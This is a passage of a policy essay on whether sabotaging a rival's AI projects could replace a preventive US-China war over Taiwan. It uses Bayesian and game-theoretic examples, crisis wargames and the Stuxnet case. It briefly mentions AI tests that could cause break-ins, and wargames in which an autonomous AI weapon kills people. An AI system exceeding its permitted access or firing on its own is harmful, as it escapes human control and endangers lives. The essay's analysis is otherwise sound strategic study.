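Even an official with no biases at all would reach different conclusions about the same outage in peacetime and during a mobilization. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. If A is the start of an attack and O is a data-centre outage, then

P(A given O) = P(O given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(O given A) × P(A) + P(O given no A) × P(no A)]

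P(A) is the prior, the probability assigned to an attack before anyone hears about the outage. For illustration, suppose the chance of an outage in a given week is 60% if an attack is beginning and 20% if not.

In calm times, with a prior of 2%, an attack would be starting in 20 of every 1,000 weeks, and 12 of those 20 weeks would bring an outage. The other 980 weeks would bring 196 outages from ordinary causes, so only 12 of the 208 outages, or about 6%, would be part of an attack. During a mobilization, with a prior of 30%, every 1,000 weeks would bring 180 outages with an attack and 140 without one, so the chance that an outage is part of an attack would be about 56%.

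The outage itself is equally strong evidence in both cases, since it triples the odds of an attack each time. The mobilization makes the difference. Several complications could push the estimate up or down:

| Situation | Chance of attack before the outage | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Calm times | 2% | 6% |
| Mobilization | 30% | 56% |
| Mobilization, with outages from ordinary causes twice as common | 30% | 39% |
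| Mobilization soon after an AI breakthrough | 45% | 71% |
| Mobilization, with officials counting one outage as two | 30% | 79% |

Ordinary outages might well become more common during a mobilization. Companies might disconnect systems as a precaution, and criminals might exploit the confusion. A break-in could even come from an AI test, like those Biddle describes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials who kept using the peacetime rate of such incidents would overestimate the danger.

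An American breakthrough would raise the prior if Washington thought the breakthrough gave Beijing a reason to hurry. The 45% in the table is an arbitrary figure for this effect. Double counting is a mistake, but a busy official could easily make it if two agencies reported the same failure in different words.

What officials should do at 56% depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If ignoring a real attack would be three times as bad as responding to an imaginary one, they should respond whenever the chance of an attack is above 25%. The mobilization alone, which puts the chance at 30%, would then justify a response before anything had failed. A mistaken missile strike could be as ruinous as a missed attack, so the threshold for launching one should be much higher. Moving ships out of port would do less harm if the alarm were false, so its threshold is lower, but Chinese officers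 would see the ships leave and begin the same calculation about American intentions.

### A Taiwan crisis game with an AI weapon

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a game from August 2023 to November 2024 to study how people react when an AI system fails during a Taiwan crisis (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game*). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 214 security experts in 48 teams, who advised an American president.

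In the Hoover Institution's briefing *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), Washington announces new missiles for Taiwan, and China responds with an exercise that looks like a rehearsal for invasion. An American carrier group arrives, and Chinese militia boats crowd its ships and fire on a helicopter. The group's commander asks to switch on an AI system that coordinates the ships' defences and can fire by itself. Nobody has used the system in a crisis before.

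The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations, though a game with 48 teams could easily miss a modest effect. Still, it is troubling that players did not clearly recommend stricter orders for a weapon that might misjudge almost one threat in three.

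In the second part, the president had switched the system on, regardless of what each team had advised, and it had killed Chinese militiamen. Some teams then learned that China was calling for calm and had withdrawn its boats from around the carrier group. Others learned that Xi had reportedly said in a secret speech that the time was ripe for unification, and that Beijing was claiming control of Taiwan's airspace. This difference did change what the teams recommended, although the accident was the same in both versions.

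The result fits Jervis's argument about context but does not test misperception, because the two versions of China actually behaved differently. The players knew that their own weapon had malfunctioned, whereas officials looking at a failed data centre would not know whether the failure was an accident. China's moves were scripted, and the game did not involve an AI breakthrough.

Teams that had chosen aggressive orders in the first part took aggressive action in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had begun with restraint. Teams may have been unwilling to revise their first judgement, or some may have been more hawkish throughout. The researchers counted intelligence-gathering as aggressive, so the percentages overstate how warlike the players were.

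Lamparth and colleagues had language models simulate the same teams. The models chose some actions more often than the human experts did, and describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The newest model they tested was GPT-4o, so this is weak evidence about the advice a government would get from AI today.

In the autumn of 2025, Keating played a later version in which a Chinese AI system killed Americans and the teams advised Xi. Every group insisted that a person approve each shot, however dangerous the crisis became. The script made the weapon malfunction anyway, so the game cannot show how much that precaution would help.

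Uncertainty about how advanced a rival's AI is does not always make people more aggressive. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security managed a crisis between fictional nuclear powers. Only some knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. The two groups' first responses did not differ significantly, and the players without this information wanted more diplomacy. They also wanted more surveillance of the rival's AI, though some worried that the rival might misread it. In the game this uncertainty was constant, however, and news of a sudden breakthrough might be more frightening.

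A rival can also misread caution. In George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team playing China faced two American security councils, one human and one run by AI. The team backed down against the human council, but against the more cautious AI council it attacked Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion. One such comparison proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that restraint after an unexplained outage would always calm a crisis.

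### What the new channels could correct

The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 are meant to reduce such errors. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments published almost the same text, but the American version uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for all AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". An American message about a "super intelligence incident" might badly alarm a Chinese official who took the phrase literally.

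In mid-November the two governments still had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a message is useful only if an innocent government would be more likely to send it than a guilty one. If Beijing would deny involvement 90% of the time when innocent and 60% of the time when guilty, its denial should lower the official's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 56% to 46%.

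Evidence that an attacker could not easily fake is more informative. If the data centre's engineers find a worn-out pump, and that finding is seven times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the estimated probability of an attack falls to about 16%. The quickest correction may therefore come from the company that owns the site, if its engineers can reach the officials deciding what to do.

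Beijing might not answer at all. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador waited about 12 hours for a meeting. Chinese officials refused calls again over the balloon in 2023. Freeman, cited by AsiaOne, thinks China's rigid hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking the initiative. If Beijing would stay silent at first whether or not it had attacked, its silence is not evidence of guilt, but American officials might find that hard to believe during a mobilization.

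Regular meetings might build better habits. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The talks did not resume until 2024. A forum on the same model could be suspended just as a crisis over Taiwan began.

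The dialogue may also take years to reach the most relevant subjects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts and would postpone discussion of red lines until the two sides trust each other more. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would start with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. Both approaches are sensible ways to keep the talks going, but in the meantime neither government would learn which AI projects the other might sabotage.

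The experts who published proposals that September were more ambitious. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only people be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang, who proposed the military hotline, would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they don't use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported them.

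Sisson's rule could prevent some accidents, but it would not forbid sabotage under MAIM, because a government would order that sabotage deliberately. The rule could also remove a useful excuse. Without it, Beijing could blame a runaway AI agent for shutting down an American power station, and Washington could choose to accept the explanation. If both had promised that no AI system could start such an attack, blaming an AI agent would mean admitting a broken promise, and American leaders would find it harder to let the matter drop.

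Lonergan points out that the September measures would not slow AI development or change the balance of power. She looks to the Cold War for guidance. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries gave 42 days' notice of large exercises in Europe. If similar notice from Beijing lowered the prior probability of attack during an exercise from 30% to 10%, the outage in the example would raise it to 25% instead of 56%. But China often announces its large drills around Taiwan only on the day they begin, and it might not want to give up the pressure that surprise puts on Taipei.

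## Whether sabotage could replace a preventive war over Taiwan

If Chinese leaders had decided to attack Taiwan before American AI made the island impossible to take, advance notice of exercises would not help, but sabotage might. If Chinese hackers could slow the American projects, China's leaders could wait, and the two countries might avoid a war. This is the most hopeful argument for MAIM, but it holds only if sabotage removes more risk of war than it adds.

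### Why a declining state might fight now

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would probably win could do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fight anyway. Fearon argues that a common answer, the lack of a world government to stop them, does not explain why they cannot find a bargain. Fearon's own explanations include the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but nothing will hold it to them once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while its odds are still good.

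Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year, and only this year and next year matter. A war costs each side 20, and the winner keeps the territory until the end. The declining state would win 80% of the time now, so fighting is worth 140 to it (0.8 × 200 − 20). Next year it would win only 30% of the time, and fighting would be worth 10 (0.3 × 100 − 20). The rising state can give up the whole yield this year, but next year it will need to offer only 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110 to the declining state, so it fights now.

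Both states would be better off if the declining state received all of this year's yield and half of next year's. It would get 150, and the rising state would get 50 instead of the 20 it could expect from a war. But next year the rising state would have no reason to hand over the half it had promised.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) stressed that the danger comes from large and rapid shifts in power. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 70%, fighting next year would still be worth 50, so the rising state would have to offer at least that much. Waiting would then be worth 150, and there would be no war.

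The shift in power can involve a whole coalition. According to Levy's *Preventive War*, German generals in 1914 thought they could beat Russia alone for years to come but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together. Chinese planners have a similar problem, since they might have to fight the United States and Japan as well as Taiwan.

To reassure Beijing, Washington would have to promise never to use its AI to support Taiwanese independence. A later president could break that promise, and by then China might be unable to respond. How far AI would shift the military balance is uncertain. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would let anyone conquer a nuclear power, but thinks it could help a country seize or hold "marginal territory valued for nationalist reasons", which could describe Taiwan. He guesses that it would favour defenders, because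 attackers expose themselves when they advance. If so, Beijing's chances of taking Taiwan could get worse even if Chinese AI kept up with American AI, and sabotaging American projects would solve only part of the problem.

### How limited conflict could help

Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, argues that some low-level military operations can prevent a war, although such operations have a reputation for making war more likely. In "hassling", a state uses limited force to weaken a rising rival so that it no longer needs to fight a larger war. In the example above, sabotage that kept the declining state's chance of winning at 70% next year would have the same effect as a slower rise.

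Delay alone may not be enough to replace a preventive war. If hackers spoil a training run and the company repeats it six months later, the shift in power is just as large and sudden, and Beijing faces the same choice. The delay is more useful if China catches up in the meantime, or if the two governments reach an agreement they can verify. Delay could also help Beijing judge American intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that limited containment gives a rising state less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so its cooperation becomes better evidence that it means well.

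Improving a state's ability to sabotage a rival can also lead to worse outcomes, because it can change how the rival behaves. Schram finds this in *When Deterrence Fails*, which models a rising state that does not know how well its rival can hassle it, and so does not know how fast it can grow without provoking hassling or war. MAIM would create similar uncertainty, because governments have to keep their hidden access secret. If Washington expected Beijing to rely on hackers, it might push its AI projects harder than it would if it feared an invasion of Taiwan. If the hackers then failed, invasion might be Beijing's only remaining option.

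### Comparing waiting, war and sabotage

Suppose Chinese leaders expect an 80% chance of being left behind in AI if they do nothing, and count being left behind as a loss of 100. A war over Taiwan would bring a loss of 60 but cut the chance to 10%, perhaps by stopping the supply of chips. Sabotage removes the risk 60% of the time. When it fails, the chance is still 80%, so the overall chance is 32% (0.4 × 0.8). Sabotage also starts a war with probability q.

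| Choice | Chance of being left behind | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80% | 80 |
| Go to war | 10% | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| Sabotage | 32% | 32 + 60q |

If q is 0.2, the loss from sabotage is 44, which makes it easily the best choice. War leads to a smaller loss than sabotage only when q is above about 0.63. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government seriously considering war might choose sabotage even if it thought sabotage was quite dangerous.

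On the same numbers, sabotage could also make war more common. With q at 0.2, sabotage is better than waiting if the chance of being left behind is above 20%, but war is better than waiting only if that chance is above 70%. Between 20% and 70%, a government that would otherwise have kept the peace chooses sabotage and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. The option of sabotage therefore reduces the overall risk of war only if the government would otherwise have gone to war in more than a fifth of the cases in which it uses sabotage. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, the share may well be lower than that.

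### What the comparison leaves out

The table includes the cost of a war that sabotage starts, but not that war's effect on the AI race. If the war set back American AI as much as a planned one, sabotage would cost 32 + 38q, which is less than the cost of a planned war for any q below 1. But China might have to fight before its fleet was ready. If an unplanned war cost 90 instead of 60, a planned war would cost less than sabotage once q passed about 0.42.

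Sabotage might also have to continue for years. If China needed five operations to get the same overall benefit, and each had a 20% chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one starting a war would be about 67%. That would be enough to make war the better choice in the original comparison. The risk from each operation would probably be higher during a Taiwan crisis, when Chinese leaders would be most tempted to fight.

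The cost of being left behind matters too. If it were 50 instead of 100, waiting would cost 40 and war 65, so there would be no preventive war for sabotage to replace. Tan assumes that the winner of the AGI race dominates its rival completely, and contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worth attempting only if the value of success is above

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage if the strike fails and I is the investment it requires. If π is 0.5 and I is 10, doubling D from 100 to 200 raises the required value from 120 to 220. A more destructive war is therefore a better reason to wait, because a state that can retaliate survives by waiting. In Tan's AGI race, waiting offers no such protection. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser suggests that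 Tan's assumption is too pessimistic, at least about China's survival.

The table also leaves out how the United States would respond. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that the country losing the race might accept an exchange that "trades its rook for an opponent's queen". If China could stop the leading American AI project and lose only a minor one of its own, the threat of retaliation in kind would not deter it. Washington might then threaten something more valuable than an AI project, which would increase the risk of war.

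In Philip Root's game-theoretic paper for RAND, published in June 2026, both countries choose whether to sabotage each other. If the game is played only once, it can end in mutual sabotage. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whether or not the other does, so both end up with 2.

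Repeated play can solve this problem if each country threatens to respond to a single betrayal by retaliating in every later round. With these payoffs, the threat works if both countries think there is at least a 50% chance of another round. An AI breakthrough or a successful first strike could end the contest, which makes future retaliation a weaker deterrent.

Root's paper gives little support to the idea that sabotage would make strikes unnecessary, because the possibility of strikes makes an already hostile equilibrium less stable. Its final version offers more hope, since the two countries might have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation if misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems threatened both.

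### The test in Iran

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme is the longest test of the choice between sabotage and war. K=1 Project's *Cyber-warfare slows down Iran’s nuclear program* summarizes David Sanger's reporting that the United States began a cyber campaign against the programme in 2006 and later ran it jointly with Israel. The campaign, code-named Olympic Games, was meant to prevent or at least delay enrichment to weapons grade. Sanger also reported that the United States included Israel partly to dissuade it from bombing Iran.

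Stuxnet, the campaign's best-known product, secretly changed the speed of the motors driving Iran's centrifuges. In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* judged that Stuxnet had failed if its purpose was to destroy all the centrifuges at Natanz, but might have succeeded for a while if the purpose was a limited setback that was hard to detect. According to a Slashdot post by masterwit, *Stuxnet Virus Set Back Iran’s Nuclear Program by 2 Years*, a German computer consultant told The Jerusalem Post that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear program by two years.

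Other sabotage followed. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and explosions damaged the Natanz site in 2020 and 2021. Iran blamed Israel for much of this.

Open war followed on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States soon joined in. Together they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in 12 days, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). They attacked again on 28 February 2026, and Trump said that preventing an Iranian bomb was one of the main objectives, according to *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes and peace talks had stalled, according to *Iran live updates* (ABC News, 2026).

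A supporter of MAIM could say that sabotage postponed the war. Fifteen years passed between the discovery of Stuxnet and the first open attack. In that time, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in the 2015 nuclear agreement, which Trump abandoned in 2018, and international inspectors kept their access to Iran's declared nuclear sites until the bombing began. *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (Murphy, 2026) reports that a year after the bombing began, Iran still had not told inspectors what had happened to the bombed sites or the uranium stored there. Sabotage did less damage than bombs but left the world better informed about what Iran was doing.

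A critic could reply that sabotage failed to replace the war. The United States and Israel had years of experience with sabotage and still bombed Iran twice. The sabotage may even have made their problem worse. Two days after the 2021 explosion at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%.

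There is modest evidence that sabotage postponed the war. A two-year delay cannot account for 15 years without open war. The 2015 agreement, American reluctance to start another war in the Middle East and the difficulty of destroying buried sites probably explain more of it. The evidence that sabotage failed to replace the war is stronger, although nobody knows whether the war would have come sooner without the sabotage.

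Even two years could matter much more in AI than in uranium enrichment, because AI advances so quickly. But the time gained would have to produce a result, such as a verified international agreement. Barnett and Scher ask what could turn a period of sabotage threats into one. Iran's 2015 agreement is one example of such a change, but the United States withdrew after three years. Trust is harder to restore after a war. In June 2026, when the United States and Iran were negotiating a permanent settlement, the UN's nuclear chief said that Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

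The Iran case also weakens the assumption that war would solve the problem. Five months into the 2026 war, experts warned that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). If a war over Taiwan reduced China's chance of being left behind to only 40%, rather than 10%, the expected loss from war would be 100 in the earlier comparison, and even waiting would be better.

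China could not count on being as free to sabotage a rival as the United States and Israel were in Iran. Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyber capabilities slightly strengthen powerful states against weaker ones, and that they are most attractive when deterrence is intact. Under MAIM, however, the country behind in AI might have to sabotage a stronger, nuclear-armed rival.

The evidence used to justify bombing Iran was also incomplete. UN inspectors said they had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but Israel and the United States attacked because they thought Iran was getting too close to a bomb. A government worried about a rival's AI might also act without proof that the rival had crossed a red line.

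### Beijing's other reasons for war

Sabotage could at best remove one reason for attacking Taiwan. Levy treats preventive war as a strategy rather than a type of war, because most wars have several causes and the contribution of the preventive motive is hard to measure. Beijing would still want the island if every American data centre shut down, and a Taiwanese declaration of independence could lead to war even if Chinese and American AI were evenly matched.

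The comparison also depends on political aims. If Chinese leaders valued a chance to win Taiwan at 30, their net loss from a planned war would be 40 instead of 70. If an accidental war offered no such chance, sabotage would then be the better choice only when q was below about 0.13.

Sabotage would do most to prevent a war if Beijing was otherwise content to wait and feared only that AI would give the United States a permanent advantage. Slowing American AI might then persuade Chinese leaders that waiting would not weaken their position. But if Washington discovered the sabotage, it might release the arms package that Trump has been holding back. Those weapons would make Taiwan harder to invade whatever happened with AI, and Chinese leaders would again have reason to think they should act soon.
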